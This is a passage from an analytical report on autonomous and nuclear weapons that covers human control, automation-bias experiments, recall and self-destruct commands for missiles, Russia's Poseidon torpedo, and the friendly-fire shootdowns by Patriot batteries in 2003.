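The piece proposes using these orders for autonomous weapons, with the surroundings determining which ones a commander may give. A commander could order "tight" or "free" against warships in the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict, but would have to order "hold" in a crowded city, where a person would authorize each attack. A named commander would be accountable for the choice.

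These orders control when a weapon may fire, but they do not make identification more accurate. If software mistakes a friendly jet for a hostile missile, "weapons tight" does not prevent the attack, because the software's classification counts as a positive identification. "Weapons free" is even riskier for an airliner if the system fails to pick up its identity signal. Switching from "free" to "hold" has no effect until the new order reaches the weapon. The American Mind's example also works only if merchant ships have left the Taiwan Strait, which is a busy shipping route in peacetime.

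### Why a person in the loop may have little control

An operator may have the authority to stop an attack but too little time to judge it. Similarly, Scharre noted in 2016 that a human chess player could still improve on a computer's moves in slow games, but added nothing with only 30 to 60 seconds per move and might even introduce errors.

An operator may also have too little information. If the screen shows only a symbol marked "hostile", the operator can approve the software's conclusion but cannot check it. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, gives its operators a more useful task. Its software automatically blocks fire near friendly aircraft. An operator then verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way before authorizing the gun to fire.

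Even with good information, people under stress can make the wrong choice. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board. CNAS blames cognitive overload, because the ship's commanders were dealing with threats from aircraft and gunboats near a commercial air route, and suggests that better automated data processing might have prevented the attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Both accounts are brief and second-hand, but in both, the people in the loop made the fatal error. The Patriot crew who shot down a British aircraft in 2003 made the opposite mistake and accepted a wrong identification from their system.

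The Patriot crew's mistake was a case of automation bias. The opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it, is algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in an online experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers.

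Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft from partly obscured pictures, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and participants were told whether the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or was still in the process.

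Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their response to AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the least AI background changed their answers 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most.

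But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, which is barely better than guessing. People that bad at a task have good reason to take advice, so the experiment is better evidence that people rely on AI than that they rely on it too much.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the study's statistical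 model. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction.

Cadets and civilians appeared equally likely to reject correct AI advice, at 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, but these figures may be too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant's first answer. However, they report 516 cadet trials, about the number expected if they had kept every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% with such advice = 519). If so, they counted some participants as rejecting the AI's advice when those participants had kept an answer that matched it.

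The cadet study gives encouraging evidence for training, but it does not prove that training made the difference. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the cadets were students doing a short exercise with no lives at stake. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there is little evidence about working operators. Those operators already matter, because US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, in the 2026 war against Iran to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

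Better software may make supervision worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more errors from automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that has seen a thousand correct identifications may hardly look at the next one. An army can also create the problem by instructing operators to trust software more than its accuracy warrants.

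### Control, judgment or command

States and scholars use competing phrases for the role people should keep. They impose different requirements, as the example of a loitering munition shows.

Supporters of "meaningful human control" generally want people to have direct influence over a weapon's use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position Devitt (2023) summarises in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls for effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. To meet this standard for supervision, a loitering munition would need a working data link and an operator who could see the target and had enough time to abort the attack and recall the munition. It should also break off its attack if it lost the link.

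American policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that the United States considers the word "control" misleading and too restrictive, because it might imply constant human input. An American delegation to the CCW talks argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment by "reflexively pressing a button" to approve its recommendations. On this view, people can exercise much of the judgment earlier, when they design and test the weapon and train its users. CNAS considers the standard met if the weapon's attack follows directly from a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack.

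The loitering munition could therefore comply without a data link. Its makers would have to test it in realistic conditions, and the commander would need to know how well it works, what it is likely to encounter and whether civilians are nearby. The standard's weakness is that "appropriate" sets no minimum, so two officials could disagree about whether the same munition needs an abort link.

Devitt proposes "meaningful human command", which keeps a person responsible for the weapon without requiring constant direct control. Before an operation, commanders would write an "advance control directive" that authorizes certain actions in certain circumstances. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they later became unable to decide. Commanders would prepare to write theirs by working with the weapon in simulations, exercises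 and trials. Engineers would slow down simulations of fast systems so that commanders could examine each decision, and speed up simulations of slow ones, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol, because people lose concentration when little happens. For a swarm, engineers could run many simulated missions and show commanders the range of results.

For the loitering munition, Devitt's approach would require a written authorization, evidence that the commander had worked with the weapon beforehand, and a named person accountable for its actions. She does not specify what the law should require in the authorization, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems will be predictable enough. The medical comparison is also limited, because a doctor can interpret a patient's directive in circumstances the patient did not foresee, while a munition can only follow its program.

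Scharre divides control into two parts, predicting what a weapon will do and correcting it. Judgment and command mainly help with prediction, while meaningful human control also requires a way to correct the weapon. Careful preparation can make a failure less likely, but it does not shorten the time needed to stop a weapon that has started to fail. A sensible rule would require a greater ability to correct weapons whose behavior is hard to predict, such as a munition that searches a large area with civilians in it.

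### Weapons too fast to supervise

Critics of strict human control object that it would defeat the purpose of a fast defensive weapon. A ship's crew switch their gun to automatic because they cannot approve each burst in time. CNAS makes a similar argument about the CBU-105 bomb, whose 40 small warheads attack within seconds of their release. If a person had to approve each attack, the bomb would need 40 operators. CNAS adds that always requiring live supervision could lead commanders to use less precise, unguided weapons and so kill more civilians.

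A crew can also limit the damage without approving each shot. They can set their gun to fire only at objects that approach at the speed of a missile, keep friendly aircraft out of its sector and turn off the automatic mode after the attack. They exercise their judgment when they choose these limits. The limits also add another maximum to the calculation, because a weapon cannot hit more wrong targets than there are within its reach. If there are no friendly or civilian aircraft in the sector, six mistaken bursts may waste ammunition but hurt nobody.

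Limiting a weapon's targets and area is a good substitute for human approval only if the targets are distinctive and few civilians are present. It works poorly for a munition that hunts vehicles in a town, where trucks look alike and people move about. But such a munition may search for an hour, so an operator with a communications link would usually have time to check its choice of target. Scharre similarly argues that when a weapon is used against people, a defender loses little by waiting for approval, because attackers on foot are slow compared with a missile.

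C-RAM is evidence that even some fast defences can keep a person in the loop. Its operators have time to authorize fire at rockets and mortar rounds in flight because software does the tracking and aiming. An attack by many missiles at once could still overwhelm the operators, which is the strongest reason for a supervised automatic mode. Even in that mode, the crew should keep a manual cut-off in case an airliner strays into the sector.

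### Controllability of the five systems

| System | Possible wrong attacks before a stop | Main means of control | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun | A few bursts | Limits on speed and sector; manual cut-off on board | Good in clear airspace, although the crew may miss the first error |
| Loitering munition | One for each munition | Limits on area, time and target; an abort link, if it has one | Poor after launch without a link |
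| Air-defence battery | About six in the example above | Supervision and weapons control orders | Depends on how soon the crew understand the failure |
| Warning classifier | None directly, but one false alarm could contribute to a nuclear launch | Officers who check other evidence | Depends on the time and independent evidence available |
| Nuclear torpedo | One | Human approval before launch | Uncertain after launch |

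The loitering munition is harder to stop than the battery, but it can do less damage if it carries one small warhead and stays away from targets that matter to nuclear forces. Poor controllability is therefore tolerable in some weapons that can do little harm, but much less so in the two nuclear systems, where even one error may be unacceptable.

The classifier does not fire anything, so the formula does not apply to it. Its controllability depends on whether officers can find an error before a leader has to decide, perhaps within minutes. An officer who sees only the classifier's output has no more evidence than an air-defence operator who sees only a symbol marked "hostile". The nuclear torpedo could allow more time, because it may travel for hours or days to reach a distant target. That time is useful only if the torpedo can receive a stop command and will respond to it.

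## Reversibility, recall and uncrewed nuclear delivery

The reversibility of an attack depends on three separate abilities:

- **Recall** means stopping the weapon before it hits anything.
- **Repair** means undoing the physical harm.
- **Redress** means undoing the political consequences by explanation, apology or compensation.

An attacker can offer redress even for a strike whose harm cannot be undone. In May 1999, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists, because intelligence analysts had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The crew could have turned back until they released the bombs. An intelligence officer had suspected beforehand that the target was wrong, but his concerns did not stop the attack. The United States apologized, paid $4.5 million to the bereaved and injured, and later agreed to pay $28 million for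 the building. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing suspended military talks, but the two governments signed a major trade agreement that November. Redress was incomplete, since many people in China still doubt that the bombing was an accident, but it was enough to prevent a wider conflict.

An attack that causes repairable damage can still lead to irreversible harm. If a drone wrecks an unoccupied radar that warns of nuclear attack, engineers can rebuild the radar and the attacker can pay for it. But the government that lost the radar may have only minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack has begun, and an explanation may arrive too late or seem like a trick. Redress takes time and some trust between governments, and a nuclear explosion in a city would leave little of either.

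### The last moment for recall

| Delivery system | Last moment for recall | Time from then until impact |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition with an abort link | Final seconds of its dive | Seconds |
| Crewed bomber | Release of its weapon | Under a minute or so for a bomb; possibly hours for a cruise missile |
| Ballistic missile | Launch | Up to about 30 minutes between Russia and the United States |
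| Uncrewed vehicle out of contact | Loss of contact | Possibly hours or days |

These times apply only if the equipment works. If an enemy jams the link to the loitering munition, the operator can't recall the munition once the jamming starts.

A crewed bomber is the easiest nuclear delivery system to recall. During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command planned to launch its bombers on warning of an attack. They would fly to a point well short of Soviet territory and turn back unless they received a coded order to continue. Commanders could therefore get the bombers off vulnerable airfields without committing the country to war.

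Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled because, as Hruby and Miller note, they have no communication with people after launch. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, say the American launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-launched ones. A president who reconsidered three minutes after giving the order could be too late to stop the land-based missiles, although they might still be almost half an hour from their targets.

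### Always and never

Governments require their nuclear forces to always be ready to launch at a moment's notice, but never to launch by accident or without authority. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) call this the "always-never dilemma" in *A Stable Nuclear Future*. They cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who thinks it is effectively impossible to achieve both.

Many safeguards against unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon also make authorized use less reliable. A coded lock on a warhead stops a rogue officer from using it, but it also stops a loyal officer if the code fails to arrive. The physicist Frankel (1990) pointed out in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that the United States had put such locks on its overseas weapons in the 1960s but still had none on thousands of weapons aboard naval vessels, where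 the navy relied on human procedures instead.

As with conventional weapons, designers have to decide what a system does when a part breaks or contact fails. They can make it do nothing without a valid order. Strategic Air Command's bombers followed this principle, so a crew whose radio broke would have turned for home. Designers can instead make lost contact a reason to launch. The Soviet Perimeter system reportedly leaned this way, since it could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

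A nuclear system that defaults to inaction when something fails protects against accidents, but it gives an enemy a reason to attack communications, since a force that receives no orders will not retaliate. Defaulting to launch removes that incentive, but a broken cable or a misread sensor can then bring a launch closer.

Some safeguards reduce readiness very little. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that American missiles pointed at the open ocean, while a Russian missile launched without a flight plan would revert to its wartime target. If so, an American missile launched by accident would land in the sea, but a Russian one would head for the United States. Either country could reportedly restore its wartime targets in about 10 seconds, so aiming missiles at the ocean by default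 would hardly delay a deliberate launch.

### A destruct command for ballistic missiles

A government could in principle blow up its own missile in flight. Test missiles often carry equipment for this, so that a safety officer can destroy one that strays. Frankel proposed fitting armed missiles with a similar system. Satellites or radars would report every launch to a control centre, where someone with the authority to order launches would decide whether each one was legitimate. If a launch was not, the centre would send the missile a secret number by satellite, triggering an explosion that would destroy the warhead in space. The government would also tell the threatened country where to look, so that it could confirm the destruction.

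Frankel found few technical obstacles. He calculated that a satellite transmitter would need no more than 12 watts. His secret number has 32 binary digits, which gives about 4.3 billion possibilities. If each missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy who guessed at random would have about a one in 43 million chance of destroying it.

Convincing the other country that the missile is harmless would be harder. The cheapest method is to disarm the warhead by radio, but the target country would still see it coming and might retaliate. A government could fake a conventional explosion, so Frankel considered setting off the warhead at very low yield, far above the Earth, where the other country's satellites could detect the X-rays. But a frightened government might mistake a nuclear explosion in space for an attack on its satellites.

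The case for a destruct command is partly legal. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to make every effort to destroy any weapon launched by accident or without authorization, or to make it harmless. Frankel argued that neither country could do so without a destruct command, and he found no official American study of one. Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, reports that the former US senator Sam Nunn urged several countries to install such devices, arguing that they would be cheaper and more effective than missile defences against accidental launches. A destruct command might also undo a mistaken order. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* argues that if the Soviet Union had retaliated after a false alarm in 1983, its commanders would have realized their mistake within minutes.

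The main objection is sabotage. According to the same essay, General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, feared that people who knew how the mechanism worked could use it to "dud" the weapon. A receiver that could destroy a missile would also be an attractive target for an adversary. Futter (2016), in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, reported that American officials were considering cyberattacks on enemy missiles and command systems.

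Frankel proposed keeping the codes in several places and splitting each code into parts, so that a spy at one missile field could disable only a small share of the force. He admitted that no arrangement could eliminate the risk of espionage. He also suggested that the system could be active in peacetime and play a different role in wartime. This would help because accidental launch is the main worry in peacetime and sabotage matters most in war, but it would not settle what to do in a crisis, when a government has reason to fear both.

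A leader who believes that a missile strike can be cancelled after launch might be quicker to order one on doubtful evidence. The ability to cancel would then do more harm than good if the destruct signal failed, or if the other country retaliated before it learned that the attack had been cancelled.

How much a state would lose through sabotage depends on the size of its arsenal. A country with 1,000 warheads that could survive a first strike might lose a tenth of them to stolen codes and still deter an attack, but a country that expected only three missiles to survive could lose its whole deterrent if three codes were stolen. The case for a destruct command is therefore much stronger for the United States and Russia than for a state with a small force. Institutional priorities may explain why the United States has not adopted one. An article from the Arms Control Association, an American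 research and advocacy group, contends that US Strategic Command has prioritized covering every target, however minor, over avoiding a mistaken launch.

Secrecy leaves some doubt about whether the United States can already stop a missile launched by mistake. The physicist Frank von Hippel has written that it has no system to deal with a mistaken launch, but a critic objected, in a reply published by the Arms Control Association, that he gave no evidence. In 2018, the US Air Force awarded Boeing $15.5 million to develop a radio receiver that can end a missile's flight. The campaign group Don't Bank on the Bomb describes this as work on missiles that could self-destruct after launch. Since test missiles need such receivers, the contract does not show that armed missiles will carry them.

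The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* describes another possibility, also for test firings, in which the missile's own computer destroys it if it goes off course. This design needs no radio link that an enemy could exploit, but it would not stop an unauthorized missile that stayed on its programmed course.

### What is known of Poseidon

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish uncrewed nuclear launch platforms, such as robotic bombers, which can patrol and return, from delivery vehicles, such as missiles and torpedoes, which carry their warheads one way. Russia's Poseidon is a delivery vehicle, but it may be able to wait at sea as a platform does.

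President Vladimir Putin announced Poseidon in 2018, together with Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that can supposedly stay aloft for days. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, describes Poseidon as a 24-metre nuclear-powered torpedo with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. Its reported top speed is 60 to 70 knots. VietNamNet's *Nga sắp kích hoạt ‘vũ khí ngày tận thế’ Poseidon*, a Vietnamese news report, gives yield estimates starting at two megatons. These figures come from Russian statements and outside estimates, and no independent test has confirmed them.

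In late October 2025, Putin claimed that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the weapon's reactor had started for the first time and run "for a certain period of time". Days later, Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, the first of three planned submarines designed around the Poseidon. The submarine can reportedly carry six of them. Nilsen, citing Russian military blogs, writes that it put to sea for trials on 17 August 2026. It will join the Pacific Fleet, for which Russia is building a dedicated Poseidon facility. Work on a second submarine, the *Orenburg*, began in 2025.

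Official and expert accounts differ on when Poseidon will enter service. VietNamNet quotes Putin as saying on 26 July 2026 that the torpedo was in the final stage of preparation for combat duty. Three months later, a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026), relayed a slower timetable from Russian experts, who described trials as still under way, expected the navy to receive the *Khabarovsk* within a year or two, and predicted the first patrols with the torpedo before 2030. On the public evidence, Russia has tested Poseidon but has not yet put it on regular patrol. Honrada, in *Новая российская подводная лодка с ядерными торпедами будет искать бреши*, cites an estimate that Russia intends to build 30 torpedoes for four submarines.

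Poseidon's degree of autonomy is also uncertain. Hruby and Miller think it is probably semi-autonomous, with a detonation point that commanders set before launch, because a weapon with such a large yield has little need to search for a precise target. They could not establish whether it follows a fixed route or steers around obstacles by itself. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own target.

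Russia has also not disclosed whether it can recall the torpedo. Dmitry Boltenkov, an expert quoted by 凤凰网, claims that Poseidon could wait in the ocean and set off when it receives a signal. If he is right, it has a receiver that might also accept an order to stop. But radio works poorly under water, and a receiver that works while the torpedo waits in one place may not work once it is deep and moving fast. Honrada also mentions a suggestion that Poseidon could form part of Perimeter. That remains speculation, but it would combine a system biased towards launch with a weapon that may be impossible to recall.

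Being unable to recall a weapon is a bigger problem when its journey is long. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that at 70 knots, Poseidon would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea. Even from near Bermuda, the journey would take more than 10 hours. If Russia launched Poseidon from the Barents Sea and could not recall it, Russia and the United States could agree on a ceasefire on the first day and the weapon could still explode on the third.

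### Hacking and loss of control

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a country could lose control of its uncrewed nuclear vehicles. In 2011, an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, which acquired its technology. If the drone had been nuclear-armed, the United States might have lost a warhead too. At worst, a malfunction could send an armed vehicle towards another country, which might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

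Someone might also take control of an uncrewed vehicle, which has no crew on board to switch off a compromised computer or cut a circuit by hand. Attackers could get in through the communications link or plant malicious software in maintenance equipment. Horowitz and colleagues also raise a possibility they consider less likely, "catalytic escalation", in which a third party hijacks one state's weapon and uses it to start a conflict with another.

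Cutting an uncrewed vehicle's communications link would close off one route for hackers, but it would also prevent recall. Designers of destruct commands face much the same choice, because any channel that lets the owner stop a weapon may let someone else interfere with it. Encryption makes interference harder, and the owner can program the vehicle to return home if it loses contact, as bomber crews would have done. Returning home suits a drone on patrol, but it defeats the purpose of a weapon meant to retaliate after an enemy has destroyed its owner's communications.

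There is no public record of anyone hijacking a nuclear-armed vehicle, and crews can also make mistakes or disobey orders. But as with nuclear warning systems, the lack of accidents so far is weak evidence of safety.

### Why a state might accept the danger

Horowitz and colleagues expect the states that most fear losing their retaliatory forces to accept the riskiest forms of automation. Such a state may see an uncrewed torpedo as a guarantee that some of its weapons will get through even after a disarming attack, while a state with a secure second strike gains little from the torpedo and takes on a new risk of accidents.

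Both states could be reasoning correctly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a fleet of uncrewed torpedoes would halve the chance of a disarming attack but add a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a nuclear accident, and that both governments consider the two disasters equally bad. A government that puts the yearly chance of a disarming attack at one in 1,000 should build the torpedoes, because they would reduce that chance by one in 2,000. If the other government puts it at one in a million, the reduction would be only one in two million, so it should not build them. The calculation leaves out the people in other countries who would bear much of the harm from an accident.

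American and Russian positions fit this pattern. The US Air Force is building the B-21 bomber so that it can fly without a crew, but officials have indicated that it will carry one on nuclear missions. Putin presented Poseidon as a response to American missile defences. Russian leaders fear that these defences, combined with precise conventional weapons, could neutralize their deterrent. In 2012, a Russian air force general said that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

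Uncrewed aircraft could also stay in the air longer. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the longest crewed B-2 mission lasted 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. Bombers that spend more time airborne are less likely to be destroyed on the ground, so their owner may feel less pressure to use them early. A ruler who fears a coup might also want uncrewed bombers because fewer people would need to be trusted with the weapons.

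Horowitz and colleagues expect Poseidon to improve Russia's deterrent only marginally, because it can reach ports and coastal cities but not inland missile fields or command bunkers. William Alberque, a former arms control official quoted in the Greek news report *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα* (Gazzetta.gr), sees part of its value in the uncertainty it creates. He also names American, British and French nuclear submarine bases as possible targets. Poseidon is usually seen as a weapon of retaliation, but a torpedo waiting near such a base could also be used in a first strike.

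### The proposed ban

Hruby and Miller propose banning fully autonomous nuclear weapons in their paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers. The ban would cover weapons that can change course, avoid obstacles or interceptors, identify a target, loiter or return home without human involvement. They wrote in 2021 that no such nuclear weapon existed. Ballistic missiles do not qualify, because people choose their targets and courses in advance.

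Hruby and Miller argue first that the technology was immature. Software still had trouble identifying objects reliably, planning routes without GPS and resisting cyberattacks, and developers were building autonomous systems before they had agreed on how to test them. Hruby and Miller also worry that if a weapon can loiter or change direction, an adversary cannot predict where it is going and may assume the worst.

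They accept that autonomy could have benefits. A weapon that evades defences may reassure its owner that it can retaliate, and one that finds its target precisely may need a smaller warhead. But they think the weapon's unpredictability tends to cancel out these gains. The ban would last until the technology is better understood and proven, and could allow some semi-autonomous functions. They do not say what would count as proof, which matters because no state can test a nuclear weapon under the conditions of a nuclear war.

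Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, two nuclear policy specialists, have suggested a narrower rule that would ban or limit fully autonomous nuclear weapons only if nobody can recall or redirect them in a crisis. This rule addresses the danger of an irrevocable attack more directly than a complete ban would. Hruby and Miller think the idea may deserve consideration later but prefer a complete ban for now, partly because it would probably be easier to verify. Recall would indeed be hard to verify, because it depends on codes and software that no state would want to show an inspector. But full autonomy also depends on software, so a complete ban would be difficult to verify too.

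Neither proposal would cover Poseidon if commanders set its route and target before launch. Banning every nuclear weapon that cannot be recalled would cover it, but would also outlaw the ballistic missiles on which most nuclear-armed states rely. A more practical rule might require that commanders be able to recall any uncrewed nuclear vehicle that goes on patrol or takes many hours to reach its target. Russia would have little reason to accept this rule without concessions, but might accept it in exchange for limits on the missile defences that Poseidon is meant to evade.

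### Reversibility of the five systems

| System | Recall | Repair | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun | None for shells already fired | Possible for equipment, not for deaths | Usually possible |
| Loitering munition | Until the last seconds with a working link; otherwise none | Possible for equipment and buildings, not for deaths | Usually possible, unless the target serves nuclear forces |
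| Air-defence battery | Seconds at most, if the interceptor accepts a destruct command | Possible for equipment, not for deaths | Difficult after the loss of an airliner, but possible |
| Warning classifier | Officers can withdraw a false alarm until a launch | None after a nuclear exchange | Very unlikely after a launch |
| Nuclear torpedo | Possible before launch; unknown afterwards | None for most of the harm | Very unlikely |

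The gun is hard to recall, but its use is acceptable because a mistaken burst usually does little damage, and its owner can apologize and pay for it. No repair or redress could make up for a failure to recall the torpedo.

A false alarm from the classifier is among the easiest military errors to reverse while officers are still checking it, because they only have to withdraw it. If a leader acts on it and launches ballistic missiles, withdrawing the alarm will not stop them unless they can be commanded to self-destruct.

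## How errors spread through networked weapons

Testing each weapon separately shows how it behaves alone, but in a network it also acts on data, software and orders from elsewhere. A missile battery may identify aircraft correctly in every trial and still shoot down an airliner because a distant radar has labelled the plane hostile. The radar may also have passed its tests, if they never included the conditions that caused the error.

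### Four ways for an error to spread

Weapons that run the same software share its flaws. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that a timing error made the battery's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists had already written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. Any other battery running that software for as long would have developed the same fault.

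Units that share data can also mislead each other. This may have happened aboard the USS Vincennes before it shot down the Iranian airliner. The ship's Aegis system gave each aircraft a track number. In one reconstruction, it listed the airliner as 4474, then switched to a number that another American ship had entered for it, and reused 4474 for a navy plane landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about 4474 would then have received data on the descending navy plane, while the airliner was climbing. *Machine Failing* also gives a simpler explanation, that the crew misread the airliner's falling distance as falling altitude.

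Errors can grow when one program's output becomes the next program's input. Suppose detection software assigns 60% confidence to its finding that a truck carries missiles, but passes on only the label "missile launcher". Software that ranks threats will treat the label as a fact, and software that assigns weapons may put the truck at the top of its list, even though both programs are working correctly.

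The fourth danger is an unplanned interaction with an opponent's machines, which nobody can test beforehand because the opponent keeps their software secret. One country's drone might turn towards any radar that tracks it, while its rival's air defences treat any aircraft that turns towards them as an attacker. These two rules could cause a shootdown that neither commander wanted. Scharre adds that an enemy who learns how a weapon reacts can provoke the reaction on purpose. He compares such interactions to those between rival stock-trading programs, so part of the evidence is an analogy. A similar incident happened between friendly forces in Iraq in 2003, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

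### The British Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado jet began descending towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery.

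The crew had about a minute to decide. Their equipment queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a radio device that replies automatically to friendly forces, and got no answer. According to Scharre, the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, which required human approval to fire. The crew approved the launch, and the missile killed both British airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several contributory factors. The software's criteria were too broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those that Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but it had not loaded the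 codes. The battery's crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The inquiry also listed "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning the battery was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring unit. They lacked the wider airspace picture that might have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

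US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British summary also says that the crew obeyed the rules, but it criticises the rules for allowing the mistake.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which let the software stay in automatic mode without firing. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed on 2 April.

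The system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at the battalion command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

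Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the F/A-18 for a missile and alerted the command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

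The accounts differ on whether the centre meant to fire and whether the radars saw the aircraft or a phantom. *Machine Failing* suggests a way to reconcile them on the second point. When Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, interference between their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the same interference may have led both batteries to report a missile, in which case the second report did not independently confirm the first.

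Accounts of the aftermath differ too. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor, while Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get approval, so the change effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested in an attack.

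### What a test could have caught

Tests and exercises had already revealed some of the faults, so better testing would not have saved the Tornado unless someone had acted on the results. *Machine Failing* cites Scharre's finding that operational testing had shown Patriot could misidentify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in training. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that IFF had performed badly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

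A test of one battery could not have revealed ghost tracks, which occur only with two or more radars. It would also have missed the delayed communications equipment and the missing IFF codes, which arose during deployment. The standby arrangement that failed on 2 April did not exist until after the Tornado was lost. To find such faults, the Army would have needed an exercise with several batteries, their command post, friendly aircraft with broken IFF and crews who had to improvise. Even that might not be enough. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

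The number of friendly aircraft made the problem harder. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi missiles in 30 days. If the software mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would report about as many false missiles as real ones. The two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 flights, so a trial with 500 flights would have had about a 2% chance of producing one. Yet by Hawley's count they made up two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, a danger that a commander who saw only the rate per flight would miss.

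### Are such accidents inevitable?

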